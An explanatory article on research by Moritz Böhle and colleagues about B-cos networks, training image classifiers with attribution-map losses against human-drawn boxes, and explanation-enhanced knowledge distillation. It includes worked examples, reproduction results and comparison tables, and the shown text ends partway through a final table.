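# Training image classifiers on their explanations: Moritz Böhle's co-authored work on model guidance and explanation-enhanced distillation

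## What are B-cos explanations, and how can a network be trained on them?

An image classifier is a neural network that gives a picture a score for each of a fixed set of classes, such as "bicycle" or "waterbird". The scores do not show which parts of the picture produced them. Researchers have therefore developed methods to compute an explanation for each decision, usually a heatmap over the image, so people can check whether the network used the bicycle or something next to it. In two papers, Moritz Böhle and three colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Saarbrücken, Germany, also used such heatmaps to train networks.

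In *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on photographs in which annotators had drawn boxes around the objects. The classifiers were trained to name the objects correctly while keeping their heatmaps inside the boxes, which is usually called model guidance. In *Good Teachers Explain*, Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues (2024) replaced the annotator with a second network. They started from knowledge distillation, which trains a small "student" network to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger "teacher", and added a penalty for differences between the two networks' heatmaps.

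Böhle, Sukrut Rao, Amin Parchami-Araghi and their senior colleague Bernt Schiele wrote both papers. Böhle describes the division of labour in his doctoral thesis at Saarland University, *Towards Designing Inherently Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2024). On the guidance paper, he and Rao did most of the study design and writing, in equal parts. Rao wrote the code for training and evaluation, Böhle made most of the visualisations, and Parchami-Araghi ran the experiments on a dataset of birds with misleading backgrounds. On the distillation paper, the three shared the design and writing equally, and Parchami-Araghi implemented and ran all the experiments. Both papers draw on an earlier design of Böhle's, the B-cos network, whose explanations come from its own computations.

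### Attribution maps and the methods that make them

The heatmaps are attribution maps, which score each input pixel by how much it counted towards one chosen class. A single photograph therefore has one map for "bicycle" and another for "person".

Such maps can expose shortcuts. Rao and colleagues show a classifier that uses a person in the image as positive evidence for "bicycle". If most bicycles in the training photographs have riders, this shortcut works well in training but fails on a parked bicycle or a pedestrian. The person is a spurious feature, which is something in the image that occurs with the label in the training data but does not define the class.

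For conventional networks, the guidance paper compares three ways of computing the map. Input×Gradient multiplies each pixel's value by the gradient of the class score at that pixel, which is how fast the score would change if the pixel changed slightly. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a straight line of images from a baseline, such as an all-black picture, to the real one. That takes many gradient computations per image, which is too slow inside a training loop, so Rao and colleagues used X-DNNs, networks without bias terms (the constants that layers normally add to their outputs). Without those constants, the output grows in proportion to the input, so the gradient stays the same all along the line from black and one backward pass gives the exact answer. GradCAM usually weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer by their gradients, sums them and keeps the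 positive part, which gives a low-resolution map.

All three are post-hoc methods, meaning that one can apply them to a network whose designers never thought about explanations.

### The B-cos transformation

An ordinary unit in a neural network multiplies its input x by a weight vector w and adds up the products. This dot product equals the length of w, times the length of x, times the cosine of the angle between them. A unit can therefore give a large output in two ways: its weights can point in the same direction as the input, or they can simply be long. Böhle, Mario Fritz and Schiele closed off the second way in *B-cos Networks* (2022). In the journal version, Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, write the new unit as

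B-cos(x; w) = (ŵ · x) × |cos(x, ŵ)|ᴮ⁻¹

where ŵ is w rescaled to length one and B is a number that the designer picks. With B = 1 the second factor disappears and the unit is linear. With a larger B, the unit shrinks its response to any input that points elsewhere.

With B = 2 and w = (1, 0), the input (5, 0) lies exactly along the weight, so the cosine is 1 and the output is 5. The input (3, 4) also has length 5, but its cosine with w is only 0.6. A linear unit would return 3, while the B-cos unit returns 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. At B = 3 it would return 1.08. The output never exceeds the length of the input, and equals it only when the input points in the same direction as the weight.

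The explanation comes from reading the same formula differently. For the input (3, 4), the unit behaves exactly like a linear unit with weights (0.6, 0), since 0.6 × 3 + 0 × 4 = 1.8. Those are its dynamic weights, "dynamic" because another input would give other values. A layer of B-cos units likewise multiplies its input by a matrix that depends on the input, and a stack of layers multiplies by one such matrix after another. Matrices in a row collapse into a single matrix. For any image x, the whole network thus computes

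y = W(x) x

A two-layer example shows how the layers collapse into a single matrix. Let the first layer have two units with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), again with B = 2 and the input (3, 4). This layer scales the two coordinates by 0.6 and 0.8 and returns (1.8, 3.2). A second-layer unit with weights (0.6, 0.8) has a cosine of about 0.99 with that vector and returns about 3.61. The product of the two layers' matrices is the row (0.357, 0.635). Multiplying this row by (3, 4) also gives 3.61, of which the first input coordinate contributes 1.07 and the second 2.54.

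Those last two numbers form a small contribution map. For an image, the contribution map for a class is that class's row of W(x) multiplied entry by entry with the input, then summed over the colour channels at each pixel. Its entries add up to the class score only if no layer adds a constant of its own, because a constant would enter the score without belonging to any pixel. Böhle and colleagues therefore removed the bias terms, including those in the normalisation layers, which rescale activations between other layers. One exception is the learnt code that vision transformers, a newer type of image network, add for each patch's position. The maps leave out this code's contribution. The researchers also changed the input encoding so that each pixel carries its red, green and blue values together with their complements, because a black pixel coded as three zeros could never contribute anything.

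This guarantees an exact summary, but the summary might still look like noise. The cosine factor is meant to make it legible. Böhle and colleagues trained with binary cross-entropy, a loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and so rewards a high score for the correct class. Each unit reaches its maximum output only when its weights align with its input, so training for high scores pushes the weights in each layer to align with patterns that images of the class share. In a two-dimensional toy problem, they kept one cluster of points fixed and changed the points that the classifier had to distinguish from it. The best weight vector changed with the competing points at B = 1, but pointed in the same direction both times at high B.

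This alignment slightly lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes, accuracy fell from 93.8% at B = 1.25 to 92.4% at B = 2.5, while the maps located objects much better. The argument from the ceiling also doesn't fully describe the networks people use. Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, pointed out that a normalisation layer placed after a B-cos layer cancels any effect of fixing the weights' length. They dropped that constraint and still got good explanations, which suggests that the explanations depend mostly on the cosine factor.

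### From a map to a training signal

Training adjusts a network's parameters by following the derivative of a loss, a number that measures how badly the network is doing. The loss can include anything that depends smoothly on the parameters, and an attribution map can meet this condition because it changes when the parameters change. If the map highlights the rider, the derivative of a loss computed from the map shows how to adjust the parameters so that the rider counts for less. The map only has to be differentiable with respect to the parameters, and Rao and colleagues left out attribution methods that fail this requirement.

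B-cos maps meet the requirement in theory, but the original code did not. The ordinary gradient of a B-cos unit differs from its dynamic weights because the cosine factor also varies with the input. For the unit above at (3, 4), the gradient is about (0.98, −0.29), while the dynamic weights are (0.6, 0). To obtain W(x), the original implementation detached the dynamic weights from the computation graph, the software's record of how each number depends on the others. The map can still be drawn this way, but it can't be used for training, because the optimiser treats the dynamic weights as constants when it should be changing them. Rao and colleagues wrote a twice-differentiable version, which can compute the map and then differentiate the map itself.

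In the same example, multiplying the ordinary gradient by the input gives contributions of 2.95 and −1.15, which also sum to 1.8. Two different maps can therefore both add up to the score, so this property alone doesn't justify choosing the B-cos map. That choice also depends on the convention of treating the cosine factor as part of the weight, which is natural given the architecture but not the only option.

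The two papers train on slightly different objects. The guidance paper uses contribution maps, which record how much each pixel added to the score and can therefore be compared with a bounding box. The distillation paper uses the dynamic weights W(x) and rewards the student when its weights point in the same direction as the teacher's. For conventional networks, it uses GradCAM instead.

### Built-in or post-hoc?

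Böhle's thesis makes a general case for building explanations into the model instead of deriving them after training with a post-hoc method. He grants that a reliable post-hoc method could explain every existing network without reducing accuracy. But reliability is hard to check, because nobody knows the true reasons behind a network's decision. With Rao and Schiele, he built a test in which certain image regions could not affect the output by construction, and some popular methods highlighted those regions anyway. He adds that small training choices can change what a network learns, while a post-hoc method works the same way however the network was trained. He concludes that designers should shape the architecture and the training together so that the model provides faithful explanations from the start.

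That is a good argument for faithfulness, but it does not show that people understand the explanations. Böhle calls the usefulness of B-cos explanations to humans intuitive, but acknowledges that he had not tested it in studies with human participants. This matters because user research he cites found that explanations raise people's trust in a model, and they might do so whether or not people understand them.

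In *B-cos LM*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025) converted language models such as BERT into B-cos form and evaluated the explanations with human judges and automatic tests. The B-cos explanations scored higher than post-hoc ones on both faithfulness and interpretability. The converted BERT lost about one percentage point of accuracy or less on two datasets and 4.2 points on a third, a set of film reviews. Highlighted words are easier to read than highlighted pixels, so the advantage over post-hoc explanations does not automatically carry over to photographs.

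### B-cos networks since the two papers

The main practical objection to B-cos networks was that they had to be trained from scratch. Böhle's thesis proposed converting existing networks instead, and Arya and colleagues developed a way to do so. A conventional network is already a B-cos network with B = 1 and bias terms, so they set B to 2, removed the biases and fine-tuned. Across twelve architectures, the converted networks were on average 2.5 percentage points more accurate than B-cos networks trained from scratch, and they reached the same accuracy 5.2 times faster. The two largest transformers with convolutional first layers gained nothing.

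Removing the biases greatly improved localisation. Arya and colleagues measured this with the grid pointing game, which tiles images of different classes into one picture and measures the share of a class's positive attribution that falls on the correct tile. A converted ResNet-18, a small standard network, scored 47.2% with its biases and 87.6% without them. Its classification accuracy was nearly the same in both cases.

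Other papers build on the B-cos design. *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025) applies it to image generation, *FaCT* (2025) combines it with sparse autoencoders to explain decisions through concepts, and *B-cos GNNs* (2026) extends it to networks that operate on graphs.

In *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks*, Arya, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025) found grid patterns in standard B-cos maps of medical images, severe enough to rule out clinical use. The patterns arise where a layer keeps only every second position of its output without smoothing it first, and they appear in the map because it reproduces the network's computation exactly. Smoothing the output first removed them. On a pneumonia dataset with a ResNet-50, it also raised the overlap between maps and annotated boxes from 4.7% to about 10%, but the share of positive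 attribution inside the boxes fell from 24% to about 20%.

The result most relevant to the two training papers comes from *How to Probe*, by Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025). They froze a pretrained network, trained only a new final layer, and found that the choice of loss for this layer strongly changed the explanation maps, including B-cos maps. Binary cross-entropy gave well-localised maps, while the more common softmax cross-entropy gave diffuse ones. Softmax depends only on the differences between class scores, so adding the same vector to every class's weights changes the attributions but not the probabilities. Gairola and colleagues built two final layers that agree on every prediction and computed maps for each with layer-wise relevance propagation, a post-hoc method. On the grid pointing game, one layer's maps scored 65.7% and the other's 11.9%.

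Rao and colleagues trained their guided classifiers with binary cross-entropy, which removes this particular freedom. Standard distillation compares softmax probabilities, so a student can in principle match its teacher's probabilities exactly and still produce different maps.

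## How can boxes drawn by people change what a classifier looks at?

A classification loss measures only whether the answer is right, so it does nothing to discourage shortcuts such as recognising a bicycle by its rider. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) proposed adding a second loss that penalises a network for relying on regions people have marked as irrelevant. Other researchers tested variants, mostly on small or artificial datasets and with different evaluations, so it was hard to tell which worked best. Rao and colleagues compared the main variants on ordinary photographs and examined how few annotations the method needs and how rough they can be.

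All the variants minimise the same kind of sum:

L = L_class + λ L_loc

L_class is the classification loss, here binary cross-entropy. L_loc, the localisation loss, compares the attribution map for one class with the boxes that annotators drew around the objects of that class. λ sets the weight of L_loc. Each class in a photograph needs its own backward pass through the network, so to save time, Rao and colleagues picked one of the classes present at random for each image in a batch and computed L_loc only for that class. At test time they scored the maps of all the classes.

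Böhle and his co-authors chose boxes over segmentation masks, which trace an object's outline pixel by pixel, because boxes take much less work to draw. But a box around a bicycle also contains the road behind the spokes, and the localisation losses differ in how they treat this background.

### Two scores and four losses

Two scores measure how well a map fits a box. Intersection over union (IoU) counts only the pixels whose attribution is above some threshold, and divides the area they share with the box by the total area covered by the pixels and the box. Thresholding discards how strongly each pixel counted. It also makes IoU unsuitable as a training loss, because a small change in the map usually doesn't change the score. The Energy-based Pointing Game (EPG) score, which uses no threshold, is the share of all positive attribution that lies inside the box.

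If an image has four pixels with positive attributions 4, 1, 2 and 1, and a box covers the first two, the EPG score is 5/8. Thresholding at half the maximum keeps the first and third pixels. Only the first is in the box, and the kept pixels and the box together cover three pixels, so the IoU is 1/3.

Three of the four losses come from earlier work. They first divide the map by its largest value, which turns the example into 1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25.

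The L1 loss is the average distance between this map and an ideal map with 1 at every pixel in the box and 0 elsewhere. In the example, that gives (0 + 0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25)/4 = 0.375. Per-pixel cross-entropy (PPCE) averages the negative logarithm of the map over only the pixels in the box, which gives about 0.69. RRR\* adds up the squared values only outside the box, which gives about 0.31. It extends the 2017 loss of Ross and colleagues, which used input gradients, to any attribution method. Rao and colleagues proposed the fourth loss, the Energy loss, which is the negative EPG score.

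The table shows what happens to each number when the map changes.

| Attributions (box around the first two) | EPG | L1 | PPCE | RRR\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 2, 1 | 0.63 | 0.375 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 4, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 4, 4, 2, 1 | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 4, 4, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, all attribution outside the box is gone. EPG and RRR\* are now perfect, but L1 has only halved and PPCE is unchanged, because both reach zero only when the map fills the whole box evenly. If the second pixel shows road, L1 and PPCE therefore push the network to use the road. The third row exposes a worse flaw in PPCE, which reaches zero although more than a quarter of the attribution still lies outside the box. L1 is the same for the second and third rows, so it penalizes an unfilled corner of the box and a leak into the background equally.

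The Energy loss counts only positive attribution, so it does not penalise a network for continuing to use the background as evidence against a class. RRR\* squares the attribution values and therefore penalises negative attribution as well.

### What the comparison found

Rao and colleagues used two standard photograph collections. PASCAL VOC 2007 has 20 classes and about 2,500 training images, and MS COCO 2014 has 80 classes and about 74,000. They started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. Most were conventional, X-DNN or B-cos versions of ResNet-50, a common convolutional network. To test whether the results held for other architectures, they added B-cos versions of DenseNet-121, also a convolutional network, and ViT-S, a small vision transformer. They computed the maps at the input, at the last convolutional layer or at one of three layers in between.

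Guidance can improve a network's localisation but worsen its classification, so there is no single best model to report. Rao and colleagues trained each configuration with three values of λ, evaluated it after every epoch, and kept the Pareto front, the set of models that no other model beat on every metric. They measured classification by the F1 score, which combines the share of the network's positive predictions that are correct with the share of the objects present that it finds. If one loss's front lies above all the others, that loss is the best choice whatever balance the user prefers.

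Sauter, Miletić and colleagues (2024), at the University of Amsterdam, repeated part of this work in a reproducibility study that carries the original paper's title. They count 480 guided models in the full design and retrained 18 of them, all on COCO. They trained each model only once, so small differences in their results mean little.

The Energy loss gave the best trade-off between EPG and F1 for every network type and both datasets, and Sauter and colleagues found the same on COCO. The L1 loss was best on IoU, with few exceptions. Sauter and colleagues could not check the IoU result because the published code lacked the thresholds. Their training runs with PPCE failed because of numerical problems.

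Later work supports the split between the two scores, EPG and IoU. *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies a different technique, but one of its comparison losses has the same form as the Energy loss, applied to a close relative of GradCAM. On CUB-200-2011, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, this loss raised the share of attribution inside the box from 78.8% to 86.6% and left accuracy almost unchanged (74.7% against 74.9%). A cross-entropy loss that also rewards filling the box scored much higher on box overlap (0.769 against 0.651), but accuracy was about one point lower. On photographs of cats and dogs, the energy-style loss put more of the attribution on the animal but reduced the overlap from 0.739 to 0.653. An attribution map concentrated on a dog's face, for example, scores well on EPG but poorly on IoU. IoU is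 the better score for finding an object's extent, and EPG is better for keeping the network off the background, which is usually the aim of model guidance.

B-cos networks were clearly ahead at the input layer, where maps show the most detail. On VOC, Rao and colleagues report an EPG score of 71.7% at an F1 of 79.4% for a B-cos network trained with the Energy loss. The highest EPG scores were 55.8% at 69.0% F1 for conventional networks and 62.3% at 68.9% F1 for X-DNNs. Rao and colleagues suspect that the noisy input-level maps of these two types are hard to optimise. All three types responded well at the last convolutional layer, where the maps are coarser and less noisy. Sauter and colleagues confirmed this for the Energy and L1 losses but not for RRR\*, which either failed to improve EPG or improved it only by lowering F1.

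### How many boxes, and how exact?

Boxes on 25 VOC images, 1% of the training set, raised a B-cos network's EPG score by up to 23.0 percentage points, while F1 fell by 0.3 points. With boxes on 10% of the images, the results were close to those with full annotation. The gain at 1% was mostly in EPG, however, as IoU rose by at most 1.4 points, with a 2.5-point drop in F1. Because most images had no box, Rao and colleagues had to raise λ to keep the two loss terms in proportion, by a factor of 100 for the Energy loss. Sauter and colleagues saw the same trend less clearly on COCO. With 10% of the images annotated, their models gained more EPG than expected but also lost more F1.

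The boxes don't need to be tight either. Rao and colleagues enlarged them by 10, 25 and 50% during training and evaluated the models against the original boxes. Results with the Energy loss stayed nearly the same, while results with the L1 loss got steadily worse as the boxes grew. In the reproduction, L1 models began to score below the unguided network on both EPG and F1 when the training boxes were 25% too large.

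Suppose the annotator's box in the four-pixel example wrongly includes the third pixel. The clean map 4, 1, 0, 0 still has a perfect EPG score, but its L1 loss is now 0.44. That is worse than the 0.375 of the original map, even though the original has attribution on the background.

If a few annotations are enough, it may be practical to draw exact outlines for those few images. Sauter and colleagues tried this on VOC, with segmentation masks on 8% of the images, and got no improvement over boxes on the same share. *AIM* (2025), by Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, including Schiele, uses no annotations beyond the class labels. Its network learns to switch off parts of its own feature maps and classifies from what remains. The paper uses the EPG score to check whether the remaining evidence lies on the object.

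Guidance also adds computing time, because a map at the input layer requires a backward pass through the whole network. Rao and colleagues found that guiding a B-cos network at a middle layer still improved its input-level maps by a similar amount, while training ran 1.7 times as fast. Nobody seems to have repeated this measurement; the Amsterdam team left it out because of the computation required. *Where Not to Learn* (2026) saves computation by calculating its attribution loss only at intervals during training. It applies guidance to agents that operate phone apps, with the box drawn around the correct element on the screen.

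### Why accuracy usually falls a little

Better localisation mostly came with some loss in F1. This is to be expected when the test photographs resemble the training photographs. Riders accompany bicycles in both, so using the rider helps a network recognise the bicycle, and guidance takes that clue away.

Both studies found a general trade-off between EPG and F1, but some models improved on both. In the original study, some X-DNN models gained 7.2 points of EPG and 1.4 points of F1, and some conventional networks guided at the last layer also improved on both measures. Sauter and colleagues found gains on both mainly in B-cos networks, where the original study had not reported them. It's hard to say which networks really benefit, because Sauter and colleagues ran each model only once and the original study chose among many models.

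Sauter and colleagues go further and question whether a classifier should ignore context at all. They showed people six pictures of real or toy cars, first cropped to the object and then in full, and collected 110 responses. Participants changed their answer 99 times after seeing the surroundings, and 80% of these changes were from wrong to right. The researchers had picked the six pictures because context seemed necessary, so the survey shows that such cases exist but not how common they are. It is still a fair objection to treating everything outside the box as a distraction. A loss on attribution maps can't distinguish a helpful clue from a spurious one, so the person who draws the box has to decide, usually for a whole class at once.

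### Does a better map mean a better-behaved network?

The Energy loss is the negative EPG score, so models trained with it unsurprisingly score best on EPG. A fairer test needs a measure that training did not optimise. Rao and colleagues used the segmentation masks available for part of the VOC test set to compute an on-object EPG score, which is the share of the attribution inside the box that falls on the object itself. Neither the Energy loss nor the L1 loss used the masks, and the Energy loss did better for all three kinds of ResNet-50, at both the input and the final layer. Sauter and colleagues saw the same trend on COCO.

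This shows that the Energy loss does not merely move attribution to any convenient spot within the box, but the test is limited. The L1 loss explicitly rewards attribution on the background inside the box, so it is easy to beat on this measure, and on-object EPG ignores attribution outside the box. Sauter and colleagues therefore computed the share of all positive attribution that falls on the object. For a guided B-cos network on 100 COCO images, this share averaged 0.16, while the ordinary EPG score averaged 0.35. On average, more than four fifths of the positive attribution still fell off the object after guidance.

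They also found that the EPG score rises with the size of the box, with a correlation of 0.82. A map spread evenly over the image would have an EPG score equal to the fraction of the image inside the box, so high averages partly reflect large objects. To correct for this, they divided the EPG term in the loss by the square root of the box's area. The resulting networks had higher F1 and lower EPG. For a box of 100 by 100 pixels, this division shrinks the training signal a hundredfold, so weaker guidance alone may explain the change.

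A harder problem is that all these scores describe the map, while guidance is meant to change what the network relies on. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* starts from the concern that attribution maps are too unreliable to be a good training signal. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) directly tested whether a network's maps match its behaviour. They pasted pictures of clothing onto unrelated backgrounds and added a shortcut that matched the label in much of the training data: a coloured square in the corner, a matching type of background, or a tint over the whole image. Then they measured accuracy on images where the shortcut no longer helped.

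Losses on the attribution map raised the share of attribution on the object by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6. The accuracy figure is a favourable estimate, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose λ for the highest accuracy on the same test images. Training on extra copies of the images with the background removed raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. They explain the difference with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less informative once people optimise it. Their losses used plain input gradients, and the improvement carried over only weakly to attribution methods that alter parts of the image and record how the output changes.

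They did not test the Energy loss or B-cos networks. Liang and colleagues provide some evidence on an energy-style loss in a conventional network. When they degraded only the background of bird photographs, at the highest severity, the guided network scored 73.0% and the unguided one 72.0%. When they degraded only the bird, the guided network scored 11.6% and the unguided one 12.7%. Both differences are in the intended direction but small compared with the eight-point improvement in the map. In a separate test, they used cross-entropy localisation losses to train networks on images of cats and dogs in which the background matched the species. One network put 61.5% of its attribution inside the target region, yet its accuracy on the animals alone was about chance, and swapping the background changed 74% of its predictions.

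B-cos networks only partly avoid this problem, even though their contribution maps add up exactly to the class score. The B-cos unit with weights (1, 0) and B = 2 returns 1.8 for the input (3, 4), and its contribution map is (1.8, 0). With a box around the first coordinate, the EPG score is a perfect 1. Yet if the second coordinate changes from 4 to 0, the output rises to 3, although the map gave that coordinate a contribution of zero. The second coordinate affects the angle between input and weights, and so the dynamic weight on the first. In a full network, pixels outside the box can likewise change the weights that apply inside it. Guiding the map removes their direct contribution to the score but doesn't penalise this indirect influence.

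## Can a student network learn its teacher's reasons as well as its answers?

Model guidance needs people to mark where the evidence is in each picture. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues instead take that information from the teacher network in knowledge distillation (KD) and pass it to the student.

Ordinary KD passes on only the teacher's output probabilities. Suppose the teacher gives a photograph scores of 4 for "bicycle", 2 for "motorcycle" and 0 for "horse". The softmax function turns these into probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. They tell the student something that the label "bicycle" leaves out, namely that the picture resembles a motorcycle more than a horse. To make the small probabilities count for more, researchers usually divide the scores by a temperature τ first. At τ = 4, the probabilities become 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The loss is

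L_KD = τ² × KL(p_T ‖ p_S)

where p_T and p_S are the softened probabilities of teacher and student. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart they are and equals zero only when they match. The factor τ² stops the training signal from shrinking as the temperature rises.

### Equal accuracy, different predictions

A student can match its teacher's accuracy while getting different images right. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) separates a student's accuracy from its distillation fidelity, which is how closely it reproduces the teacher's predictions. The paper's simplest measure of fidelity is agreement, the share of test images on which both networks choose the same class. When one ResNet-50 taught another on ImageNet, the student was slightly more accurate than its teacher (75.3% against 74.8%), but the two agreed on only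 85.5% of the images.

The student had the same architecture as the teacher, so it could have matched the teacher perfectly by having the same weights. Stanton and colleagues traced much of the failure to the training process. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, a ResNet-20 student agreed with its ResNet-20 teacher on only 79% of the images it trained on after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. Training reached the perfect solution only when the researchers started the student more than a third of the way from random weights to the teacher's.

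A student may agree with its teacher simply because both are accurate. If one network is right on 95% of images and another on 75%, they must agree on at least 70%, even if neither taught the other. As a control, Stanton and colleagues distilled a second student from a different teacher. This student often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as the first teacher's own student did.

A student with higher fidelity to its teacher is not always more accurate. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that on small datasets, students gained more from distillation when they agreed more with the teacher, although agreement never reached 100%. In language models, however, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation between fidelity and accuracy.

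### Adding the teacher's map to the loss

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues call their method explanation-enhanced knowledge distillation, or e²KD. It adds one term to the loss:

L = L_KD + λ × (1 − cos(E_T, E_S))

E_T and E_S are the teacher's and the student's explanations for the class that the teacher predicts. These explanations are GradCAM maps for conventional networks and dynamic weights for B-cos networks. The cosine compares the two explanations as vectors and equals 1 when they point in the same direction.

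Suppose a teacher's map assigns 4 to a bicycle, 1 to its rider and 0 to the road. A student with the map (1, 4, 0) might produce the same probabilities as the teacher, making L_KD zero. But the cosine between the two maps is 8/17, or 0.47, so the explanation loss is 0.53. A student with the map (8, 2, 0) has no explanation loss, because the cosine depends only on the relative sizes of the values.

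The teacher's map replaces the human boxes used in model guidance and requires no annotation. A box only separates inside from outside, but the map has a graded value at every point, so it can favour a wheel over the gaps between its spokes. However, the student also learns the teacher's reliance on irrelevant features, because the loss has no other standard for what is relevant.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues set three requirements for a faithful student. Its answers should agree with the teacher's, because users may be annoyed when a new model changes the answers they are used to. It should rely on the right features if the teacher does, even when the student's training data are biased; they test this on the bird dataset Waterbirds-100. Its explanations should also remain as interpretable as the teacher's.

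### ImageNet with few images

The owner of a teacher network may be unable or unwilling to share its training data, so a good distillation method should work with little data. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues distilled a ResNet-34 into the smaller ResNet-18 using either 50 images per class (about 4% of ImageNet's training set), 200 per class, or the full set.

They compared e²KD with several other methods, including CAT-KD, which Guo, Yan and colleagues had proposed a year earlier in *Class Attention Transfer Based Knowledge Distillation* (2023). CAT-KD also matches maps between teacher and student. The table gives accuracy first and agreement second, both in per cent.

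| Student | 50 per class | 200 per class | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, no teacher | 23.3 / 24.8 | 47.0 / 50.2 | 69.8 / 76.8 |
| Conventional, KD | 49.8 / 55.5 | 63.1 / 71.9 | 71.8 / 81.2 |
| Conventional, e²KD | 54.9 / 61.7 | 64.1 / 73.2 | 71.8 / 81.6 |
| Conventional, CAT-KD | 32.2 / 34.5 | 55.7 / 60.7 | 70.9 / 78.7 |
| B-cos, no teacher | 32.6 / 35.1 | 53.9 / 59.4 | 68.7 / 76.9 |
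| B-cos, KD | 35.3 / 38.4 | 56.5 / 62.9 | 70.3 / 79.9 |
| B-cos, e²KD | 43.9 / 48.4 | 58.8 / 66.0 | 70.6 / 80.3 |
| B-cos, CAT-KD | 53.1 / 59.8 | 58.6 / 66.4 | 63.9 / 73.7 |

With 50 images per class, the explanation term added 5.1 percentage points of accuracy for the conventional student and 8.6 for the B-cos student. The gain was similar (8.1 points) when the teacher was a B-cos DenseNet-169, whose architecture differs from the student's.

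Explanation maps plausibly help most when images are scarce because each map carries a lot of information. If teacher and student were purely linear, matching their dynamic weights for a class on one image would determine the direction of the student's weights for that class on every image. Real networks apply different weights to each image, so the student still needs many examples, but the maps let it learn more from each.

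With all the images, the gain in accuracy fell to zero for the conventional student and to 0.3 points for the B-cos student. The paper doesn't report how much results varied across repeated runs, so the 0.3-point gain may be noise. Training length mattered more. With 100 epochs, plain KD reached 70.6% and e²KD 70.7%, while the longer schedule in the table brought plain KD to 71.8%.

At 50 images per class, agreement rose only slightly more than accuracy, so much of that rise may reflect the students' higher accuracy. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues do not report a control with an independent teacher, which could separate this effect from closer imitation of the original teacher. The conventional student trained on all the images offers a cleaner comparison, because its agreement rose by 0.4 points while its accuracy did not change.

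Other methods sometimes beat e²KD. At 50 images per class, CAT-KD beat it by 9.2 points on B-cos networks, and ReviewKD, which matches the networks' intermediate activations, beat it by 3.6. With the full data, however, both methods produced B-cos students that were less accurate than one trained without a teacher. In these comparisons, e²KD was always at least as accurate as plain KD.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also tried distilling with images from an unrelated dataset. They trained a B-cos student only on photographs from SUN397, a collection of scenes, using probabilities and explanations from an ImageNet-trained DenseNet-169. On ImageNet's test images, the student scored 14.9% with plain KD and 19.8% with e²KD. The relative improvement is large, but ordinary training on labelled ImageNet images gives 68.7%. With the datasets swapped, the student scored 53.5% with plain KD and 54.9%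 with e²KD, against 57.7% for ordinary training.

### Which design choices matter?

CAT-KD and e²KD look similar but gave very different results on conventional networks with few images. CAT-KD trains the student on the true labels and on class activation maps, which are nearly the same as GradCAM maps. It uses the maps for every class and shrinks them to 2×2 cells.

Guo and colleagues found that a network can learn to classify images almost entirely from such maps. On CIFAR-100, a small network that saw neither labels nor probabilities reached 76.2% accuracy from a ResNet-50's maps, compared with 70.5% from ordinary training. Reducing every map value to 0 or 1 lowered accuracy by less than a point in their tests, so they concluded that the location of the active regions matters more than the exact values. They found that smaller maps usually worked better. One student scored 72.5% with 2×2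 maps and 67.9% with 8×8.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues turned CAT-KD into e²KD one step at a time, using conventional networks and 50 images per class. Keeping the full 7×7 maps lowered accuracy from 32.2% to 24.4%. But the CAT-KD code averages the loss over the cells of the map, so a larger map weakens the training signal. After they corrected for this, accuracy with the full maps was 35.0%. The same weakening might explain part of the advantage Guo and colleagues found for small maps, although they used a different dataset.

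The next step replaced the true labels with the teacher's probabilities and restricted the maps to the teacher's predicted class, which raised accuracy to 53.1%. The experiment cannot separate these two changes, but plain KD without maps already scores 49.8%, so most of the gain probably comes from the probabilities. Switching from class activation maps to GradCAM made almost no difference (52.9%). The researchers did not repeat these steps with B-cos networks, so the ablation doesn't explain why CAT-KD did so well for those networks with few images.

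### Do the explanations carry over?

Plain distillation already transfers some of a teacher's explanations. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues cite earlier evidence that a student's GradCAM maps resemble its teacher's more than an independently trained network's maps do. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) found that distilled language models likewise shared more of the teacher's salient interactions, the combinations of inputs that strongly affect the output, than undistilled ones did.

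The student may lose fine detail, though. Czufarow and Babin (2026), in *Transferring Visual Explanations*, distilled a ResNet-152 into a ResNet-34 under five settings and measured how much of each explanation map fell on the object. For coarse GradCAM maps, the share held steady or rose slightly in the best settings. For a sharper, pixel-level variant, it fell in all five, and the smallest drop was about 8%. Both scores improved for a vision transformer student. The scores compare the maps with object outlines, not with the teacher's maps, so a lower score does not prove that the student's explanations diverged from its teacher's.

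Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used the VOC photographs to test whether a student inherits a particular kind of explanation. They took two B-cos teachers from the guidance paper, one that had learnt to keep its attribution inside the object's box (high EPG) and one that had learnt to fill the box (high IoU).

| | EPG teacher: EPG | IoU | F1 | IoU teacher: EPG | IoU | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
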